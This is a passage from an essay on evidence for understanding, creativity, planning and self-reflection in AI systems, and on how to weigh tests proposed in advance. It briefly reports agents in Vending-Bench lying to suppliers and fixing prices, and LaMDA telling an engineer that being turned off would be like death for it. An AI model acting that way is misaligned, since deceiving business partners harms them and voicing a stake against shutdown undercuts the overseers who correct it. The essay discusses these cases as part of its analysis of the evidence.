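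Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), propose looking at internal mechanisms instead. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

- **Conceptual**: the model has an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge's name and descriptions of it.
- **State of the world**: it represents how things currently stand and updates this as they change. The Othello model does this for the board.
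- **Principled**: it uses a compact rule that covers many cases, where it could have memorised each one.

Researchers have found an example of the last kind in small networks that learn to add numbers around a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can memorise the answers in its training data and later develop a single trigonometric method that also works for sums outside that data.

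Queloz and Beckmann add that a model may contain a general method alongside many shortcuts, and use different ones on different occasions. That would explain how it can define a rhyme scheme but fail to follow it. It also means that whether a model understands may depend on the subject and task. Searle would not accept any of these mechanisms as understanding, since a person could carry them all out by hand. But anyone who holds that view needs another way to tell who understands.

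### Whether creativity requires an intention

Many philosophers think creativity requires more than a new and valuable result, most often intention. Berys Gaut gives the example of someone who accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original picture through luck rather than creativity. Gaut also denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires. Paul and Stokes think a sunset cannot be creative either, because "creative" is a word of praise, and praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do.

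Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, call this the intentional agency condition. They define intentional agency as acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. They agree that accidents are not creative and assume that current AI has no intentional agency, but argue that AI can be creative anyway.

Part of their case is about how people use the word "creative". They searched collections of books and news articles and found a sharp recent rise in the use of the phrase "creative AI". This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because the phrase also appears in sentences denying that AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine.

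Pearson and colleagues' account of accidents is more persuasive. They suggest that the paint-spiller lacks an ability, since knocking over the paints again would almost certainly make a mess. A creative person or system is organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not by chance. An intention is good evidence of this ability, because someone who sets out to do something and succeeds probably did not succeed by luck. Repeated success, or the ability to adapt when something goes wrong, can serve as evidence instead. If a sealed box kept producing masterpieces, they would call it creative without knowing what was inside.

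This account explains why Emily Brontë counts as creative although she published only one novel. She planned *Wuthering Heights* and solved many smaller problems while writing it, so she could very probably have written another. Praise is harder for the account to explain. Pearson and colleagues say that calling an AI creative expresses approval of its ability without implying that it deserves credit. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the whole point of calling something creative is to give it credit, but it seems a reasonable description of how people admire a good chess program.

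Pearson and colleagues may also concede too much when they say that AI systems cannot represent their outputs before producing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it, and changing this representation changed the line. The representation seems to have done part of what an intention does, which is to guide the work towards a result chosen in advance, although nobody has shown that the model consciously wanted to write about a rabbit.

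Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends only on the product, which must be new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity also depends on how the product came about, on the producer's relationship with a wider culture, and on what the producer is like as a person. They think agents already have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest forms, but lack ontological creativity. Nature similarly makes beautiful shells without intending to.

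On one account, an agent would need three things for ontological creativity. The first is intrinsic motivation, an interest in a problem for its own sake. The second is continual learning, so that making one work changes how the agent approaches the next. The third is intentionality and a personality, which on this account require consciousness.

The case for learning seems weaker than the other two. A composer who lost the ability to form new memories could still write a creative piece, although their work might stop developing. Motivation matters more because it affects which problems an agent chooses, and people chose the problems behind nearly all the results so far. If intention requires consciousness, no creativity test will settle whether a machine is creative in the ontological sense, because none of them measures consciousness.

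### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematics offers a useful check on these views because its results do not depend on who produced them. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. By this definition, proving something does not require understanding, and a computer can check the proof. But Nesterov points out that mathematicians do not write their papers this way, because their readers want to follow the argument.

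The formal definition leaves out an understanding of why a result is true, as the mathematician Najib Idrissi explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He imagines an AI settling a question that has bothered him for years. He thinks knowing the answer would have value in itself, but if the proof were a huge check of separate cases, he would not be satisfied until he knew what made the answer true. He cites William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this.

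Idrissi wants to gain understanding himself, and a machine could help him do that whether or not it understood anything, just as a good textbook can. Moshkovitz needed AI help to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so people already use models to explain proofs as well as to find them.

Idrissi's experience gives some evidence about the models, though. He finds that they write several paragraphs about elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. An author who understood a proof would normally know which step mattered most. If models learn to identify that step, simplify the argument and see where else it applies, Dennett would say that they understand the proof, while Searle would say that they had become better at imitating someone who does. The disagreement makes little difference to a mathematician who uses the explanation.

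### Plans as commitments

Planning raises a different question, about intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it settles a question, rules out some later options and raises new questions about means. If you decide on Monday to take the nine o'clock train on Friday, you stop weighing up whether to go, turn down a meeting that would clash with the train, and start working out how to get to the station.

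Bratman thought people need intentions because they have limited time to think. Without intentions, a person would have to reconsider everything at every moment and could not coordinate Friday's actions with Monday's. Language models also have limits, including the size of the context window. In 1988, Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, used his theory to design artificial agents that would not constantly reconsider their decisions.

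This describes more exactly what went wrong in the shops. Claudius's decision to stop offering discount codes did not last, so it did not function as an intention. Luna's handbook did not rule out any options until Andon Labs told Luna to look for the handbook. For a written plan to function as an intention, later decisions must depend on its contents.

An agent can also be too committed. Bratman expected agents to resist reconsidering their intentions unless circumstances clearly call for it. Some AI agents have persisted when they should have reconsidered. The agents that attempted six-day research projects kept to an approach that their reviewers had criticised, and one MerchantBench agent went on removing products because of a false belief about its customers. The choice of "rabbit" as a rhyme is a small example of a commitment that worked, since it shaped the earlier words of the line.

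Because Bratman describes intentions by what they do, a system could have them in this sense without being conscious. The evidence so far suggests that agents have them unreliably, and that notes and compulsory checks help. Searle would object that such a system's plans have meaning only for the people who read them. But this objection applies equally to reliable and unreliable agents, so it cannot explain why one shop succeeds and another fails.

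### Whether a report needs a subject

A phone can accurately report that its battery is low, and the report depends on the state of the battery, but few people would say that the phone has a self. Accurate self-reports therefore do not require a subject, in the sense of someone who has experiences. It is harder to say whether self-reflection requires one.

John Perry, another American philosopher, described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was making the mess. He had already believed that some shopper was spilling sugar, but he stopped to fix his own bag only once he thought of that shopper as himself. To be self-reflective in this sense, a system must connect information about itself with its own actions because the information is about itself. Researchers can test for this connection without deciding whether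 the system has experiences. The robot that heard its own voice had a very simple version of it.

It is not obvious what "I" should refer to when a language model uses it. It could be the trained network, which may be running thousands of conversations at once, or a single conversation, or the character the model is playing. Cole's argument about the Chinese room illustrates the same problem. One program could answer questions in Chinese and in Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and each speaker could deny knowing the other's language. Claudius seems to have lost track of its character when it promised to wear a blazer while delivering products, although its underlying network had not changed.

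An injected concept exists in the activations of one run, so a model's report of it is best understood as being about that run. Even if the model represented its own representation of the concept, that would not show that detecting the concept felt like something to anyone. Jefferson had this kind of experience in mind when he asked for felt emotion, and experiments on the accuracy of reports do not address whether it is present.

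Planning and reflection may also matter for moral standing, meaning whether a being's interests count for its own sake. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings, or only those that can suffer, have moral standing. On that view, an AI's ability to plan matters only as indirect evidence of consciousness. Agency-based accounts, some of which descend from Kant, hold that the ability to set goals and reflect on one's reasons can be enough. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats consciousness and robust agency as separate ways an AI system might gain moral standing. Under an agency-based account, evidence about planning and self-reflection would bear directly on how people should treat AI systems. But the reflection these accounts require includes evaluating one's own aims and being able to change them, which is much more than noticing an injected thought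 or running a shop for someone else.

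## Tests proposed in advance and what a pass would show

People who disagree about what creativity or understanding is can still agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for it. This makes it harder for critics to dismiss a machine's method once they know how it works, as Turing complained they did. It also makes it harder for enthusiasts to pick the most impressive item from everything a model has produced and present it as if they had expected it.

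### How much a result is worth

A result is evidence for a capacity if it is more probable when the capacity is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the capacity is present) / P(result if it is absent)

To update on a result, multiply the odds you gave before the test by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

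Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can plan. In an easy test, the model writes a business plan, which it could do just by imitating the many plans it has read. In a harder test, it has to keep a business solvent through a shock that nobody has written about. With some invented numbers:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the model can plan | 95% | 60% |
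| Chance of a pass if it cannot | 90% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 20 |
| Probability that it can plan, after a pass | 51% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Probability that it can plan, after a failure | 33% | 29% |

Passing the easy test does almost nothing to distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predicted it. The more informative result is a failure on the easy test and a pass on the hard one.

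The same numbers show why it matters to fix the test beforehand. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests as hard as the second one and reports only one that the model passed. A model that cannot plan will pass at least one of them 46% of the time, and a model that can plan almost certainly will. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 2. Readers of the report can't correct for this because they don't know about the other 19 tests.

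Announcing a test for a language model can make the results less reliable, because the announcement may end up in the model's training text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 partly from its recall of the original paper. One solution is to publish the scoring rule in advance but keep the questions secret.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, argued that Turing's imitation game had encouraged programmers to build systems that merely trick people. They proposed a test based on Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. An artificial agent passes if it meets these conditions:

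1. It produces some output.
2. The output results from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. If the agent learns, they could work out which data led to the output.

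For neural networks, the test can also be far too easy, depending on what "explain" means. Developers can explain any output in general terms, by saying they trained the network on certain text and a program picked words according to the network's probabilities. They can rarely explain why it wrote a particular word. Anthropic's researchers needed special tools to trace the choice of "rabbit" in one couplet. If an explanation has to be that detailed, almost everything a language model writes will pass, including clichés and arithmetic mistakes.

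A pass in this sense has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a failure mostly shows that researchers have good tools. The rabbit couplet might have passed before Anthropic studied it and failed afterwards, even though its text was the same.

Riedl's revision drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story, and sets any constraints they like. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee who is an expert on that type of work can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets every constraint. The work doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage.

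To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another after each pass until the machine fails. Riedl's formula averages the number of the first challenge failed with each evaluator. If a machine passes 5, 8 and 11 challenges with three evaluators, it first fails on challenges 6, 9 and 12, so its score is 9. There is no score at which a machine counts as creative.

In 2014 no story generator could pass, partly because most needed a description of the story's world in advance. Language models now handle requests like this routinely. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes Riedl's view that doing as well as an average person would be compelling evidence of intelligence. Such a result is weaker evidence of originality, because the evaluator thought of the talking cat. A failure today would be more informative than a pass, which shows mainly that the model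 can follow complicated instructions, as nearly everyone already believes it can.

### A game as good as Go, and general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed much harder tests. One is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

Judges could measure some of the game's depth by having a program like AlphaZero learn it, then checking whether stronger versions keep beating weaker ones. Elegance is harder to measure, and people might need years of play to decide whether the game was as good as Go. A pass would be strong evidence of creativity, especially if the machine had picked the game itself rather than leaving people to choose from a million candidates. A failure would be only weak evidence against creativity, since hardly any people could pass either.

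Hassabis's other test, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Elon Musk objected, a Greek physics blog reports, that the test sets the bar at superintelligence because Einstein was so exceptional. This is a good reason not to treat a failure as evidence that a system lacks ordinary human creativity, but it does not make a pass less impressive.

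*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts a failure. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models have mastered finding patterns and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing a new kind of explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his reasoning. AI systems typically learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and around 1911 there was very little error to reduce, because Newton's physics worked extremely well apart from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had tried to explain that discrepancy with a hidden planet, and a system trained only to fit the data would probably have done the same. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would not feel their own weight, and concluded that someone experiencing gravity or acceleration cannot tell which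 it is.

With a 1911 cutoff, a model might simply read that idea in its training data, because Einstein published it in 1907 and developed it in 1911. The remaining work was still very hard, but Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. A 1906 cutoff would better test the step he thinks is impossible. If the model failed, researchers could add hints until it succeeded and use the hints needed to measure the difficulty, as Gowers suggests.

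### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built the kind of model this test would need. The largest described in detail is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise Hassabis's question about relativity but do not report a trial. Talkie could not be used for the test because general relativity was already famous by its 1930 cutoff.

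They did test whether talkie could write programs in Python, which appeared about 60 years after the model's cutoff. They showed it a few examples and gave it 100 chances at each problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, they gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but developing a new theory of gravity would be far harder.

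In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller model, TypewriterLM, from 54 billion tokens of text dating from 1700 to 1913. It scored 27.9% on difficult multiple-choice questions from school science tests, and Talkie scored 35.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. Some of the questions depend on later knowledge, but models this weak would probably fail Hassabis's test whether or not language models can be original. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than current systems.

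Old-text models also learn information from after the period they are meant to represent. Libraries add notes to scanned books, and a later edition may contain a modern introduction. Despite a filter meant to remove such text, talkie picked up information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Developers can also introduce modern ideas when they train a model to hold a conversation, as Levine and colleagues did by having Claude judge talkie's answers. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building their model's training answers almost entirely from words in the original documents.

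Leaked text limits how much evidence a pass can provide. If there is a 5% chance that it would let an unoriginal model produce the theory, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1/0.05, or 20.

There has been at least one attempt at rediscovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names a project called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla trained a related series of models with about 3.3 billion parameters. One of them, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before Einstein published special relativity. Another, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, had further training on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But people chose those experiments knowing they had led to new physics, which gave the model a large hint. A good score shows that the model can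 reason about an anomaly someone has pointed out, which is much less than finding a new theory. According to the Greek blog, no system had passed Hassabis's test as of October.

A cheaper approach would be to give a modern model an old problem in disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this by asking a model with 20 billion parameters which of two explanations was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. Three cases came from the history of science and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, compared with 50% for guessing. It still got special relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called. Disguise may therefore not work for theories with famous formulas, possibly including general relativity, which the researchers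 did not test.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds whose hidden laws no training text could describe. If the systems found simple theories of those worlds but not of ours, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

### Questioning a system that has never heard of minds

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a similar quarantine for questions about the self in their AI Consciousness Test, which they explain in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* It tests for experience, which goes beyond the accurate self-reports in the previous experiments. They point out that nearly every adult easily grasps stories about people swapping bodies or surviving death, and suggest that this is because people know from their own experience what it is like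 to exist.

The tester first keeps the system from learning about consciousness or neuroscience, then asks increasingly difficult questions:

- Does it think of itself as anything other than its physical self?
- How does it deal with ideas such as body swapping and an afterlife?
- Can it discuss philosophical problems about consciousness?
- Does it invent and use ideas of this kind without any human help?

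Schneider and Turner consider a pass sufficient evidence of consciousness but not a requirement for it, since a baby would fail. A failure would therefore show little, while a pass would be much more informative if the quarantine had worked.

It is hard to see how this could work for a language model. Cutting the model off from the internet after training would be too late, and filtering the training text would mean removing far more than philosophy books, since almost every novel describes what people feel, remember and fear. Removing all of this would be much harder than keeping out Roosevelt, which talkie's developers could not do, and the model might not have enough language left to understand the questions.

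A pass might also have a more practical explanation. Software can move from one machine to another, so a robot that knew this about itself could develop an idea of body swapping. Nautilus raises another difficulty, which is finding someone the test would persuade. They would have to doubt that the AI was conscious, but not so strongly that they would reject anything it said as evidence.

### The gaming problem

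Schneider and Turner wanted a quarantine because a system that has read about consciousness can talk about it convincingly without being conscious. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem in an essay carried by YFile (2023). They discuss LaMDA, a Google language model that wrote to the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". Such a statement is good evidence of fear when it comes from a person. But LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of text in which people express fear, so it could be expected to produce the statement whether or not it felt fear, and without any intention to deceive.

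Tests for pain in animals don't have this problem, because an animal such as an octopus hasn't learned what people find persuasive. Researchers look for signs such as an animal tending its wounds, or giving up something it values to avoid a severe enough harmful stimulus. But a robot can be built to imitate physical signs as well as verbal ones. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press on it. It only has to measure the pressure and produce the expression a person would.

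Training on human text makes a system much more likely to show the sign even if it lacks the capacity, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Andrews and Birch conclude that such a sign offers no evidence at all. That seems slightly too strong, because the ratio could remain a little above 1. The sign's weakness as evidence also doesn't show that the capacity is absent. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, likewise says that bad reasons for thinking chatbots conscious leave open whether they are.

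Andrews and Birch would rather look for features of a system's internal design that it could not imitate, but they think current theories of consciousness are too closely based on humans to say which features matter. They recommend studying animals whose sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses and bees, to find out what they have in common.

Tests of self-reflection in the narrower sense are harder to game, because a researcher can ask a model about a state that no training text describes. Concept injection tests do this, but the trials with strange prompts showed that a model can still give the right answer without identifying what caused its unusual state.

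### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed what he calls a modern Turing test. According to Fortune (2023), an AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and putting it on sale. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the target as $1 million in profit, which is slightly harder. Suleyman accepted that a person would still have to approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

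In 2023 he predicted that AI would be creating and selling products by itself within two years. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he called the test the next big milestone he was watching for, which implies that he did not know of any AI that had passed it. None of the agent-run businesses with published accounts has passed either. Andon Market, which also started with $100,000, was losing money.

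His 2026 version requires the AI to make the money "legally", which matters because some agents in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers and fixed prices. But Agarwal's summary does not mention a product or an online business, and without that requirement the test would be much too easy to pass by luck. An agent that kept making fair bets until it had either $1 million or nothing would succeed 10% of the time. If 20 agents tried this separately, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%.

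Selling a product involves luck too, because a few products become fashionable for reasons nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent that is good at planning passes 40% of the time and one that is not passes 5% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how many other attempts there were:

| Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 pass in 1 attempt | 8 |
| 1 pass in 10 attempts | 0.13 |
| 3 passes in 10 attempts | 21 |

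One pass in ten attempts is evidence against good planning, because an agent that planned well would probably have passed more often. If a company published only the pass, readers would think the result favoured good planning by 8 to 1, when the ten attempts together count against it by about the same factor. Anyone running the test should therefore announce every attempt before it starts.

A single failure should not count heavily against an agent, since its likelihood ratio would be 0.63 and most competent people would also fail to multiply their money by ten. A pass is more informative, but it would show commercial success more directly than long-range planning. An agent might reach $1 million in six weeks with one lucky product and never have to revise a decision. Judges could check for this by having the agent record its forecasts and its reasons for each large purchase before the results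 came in.
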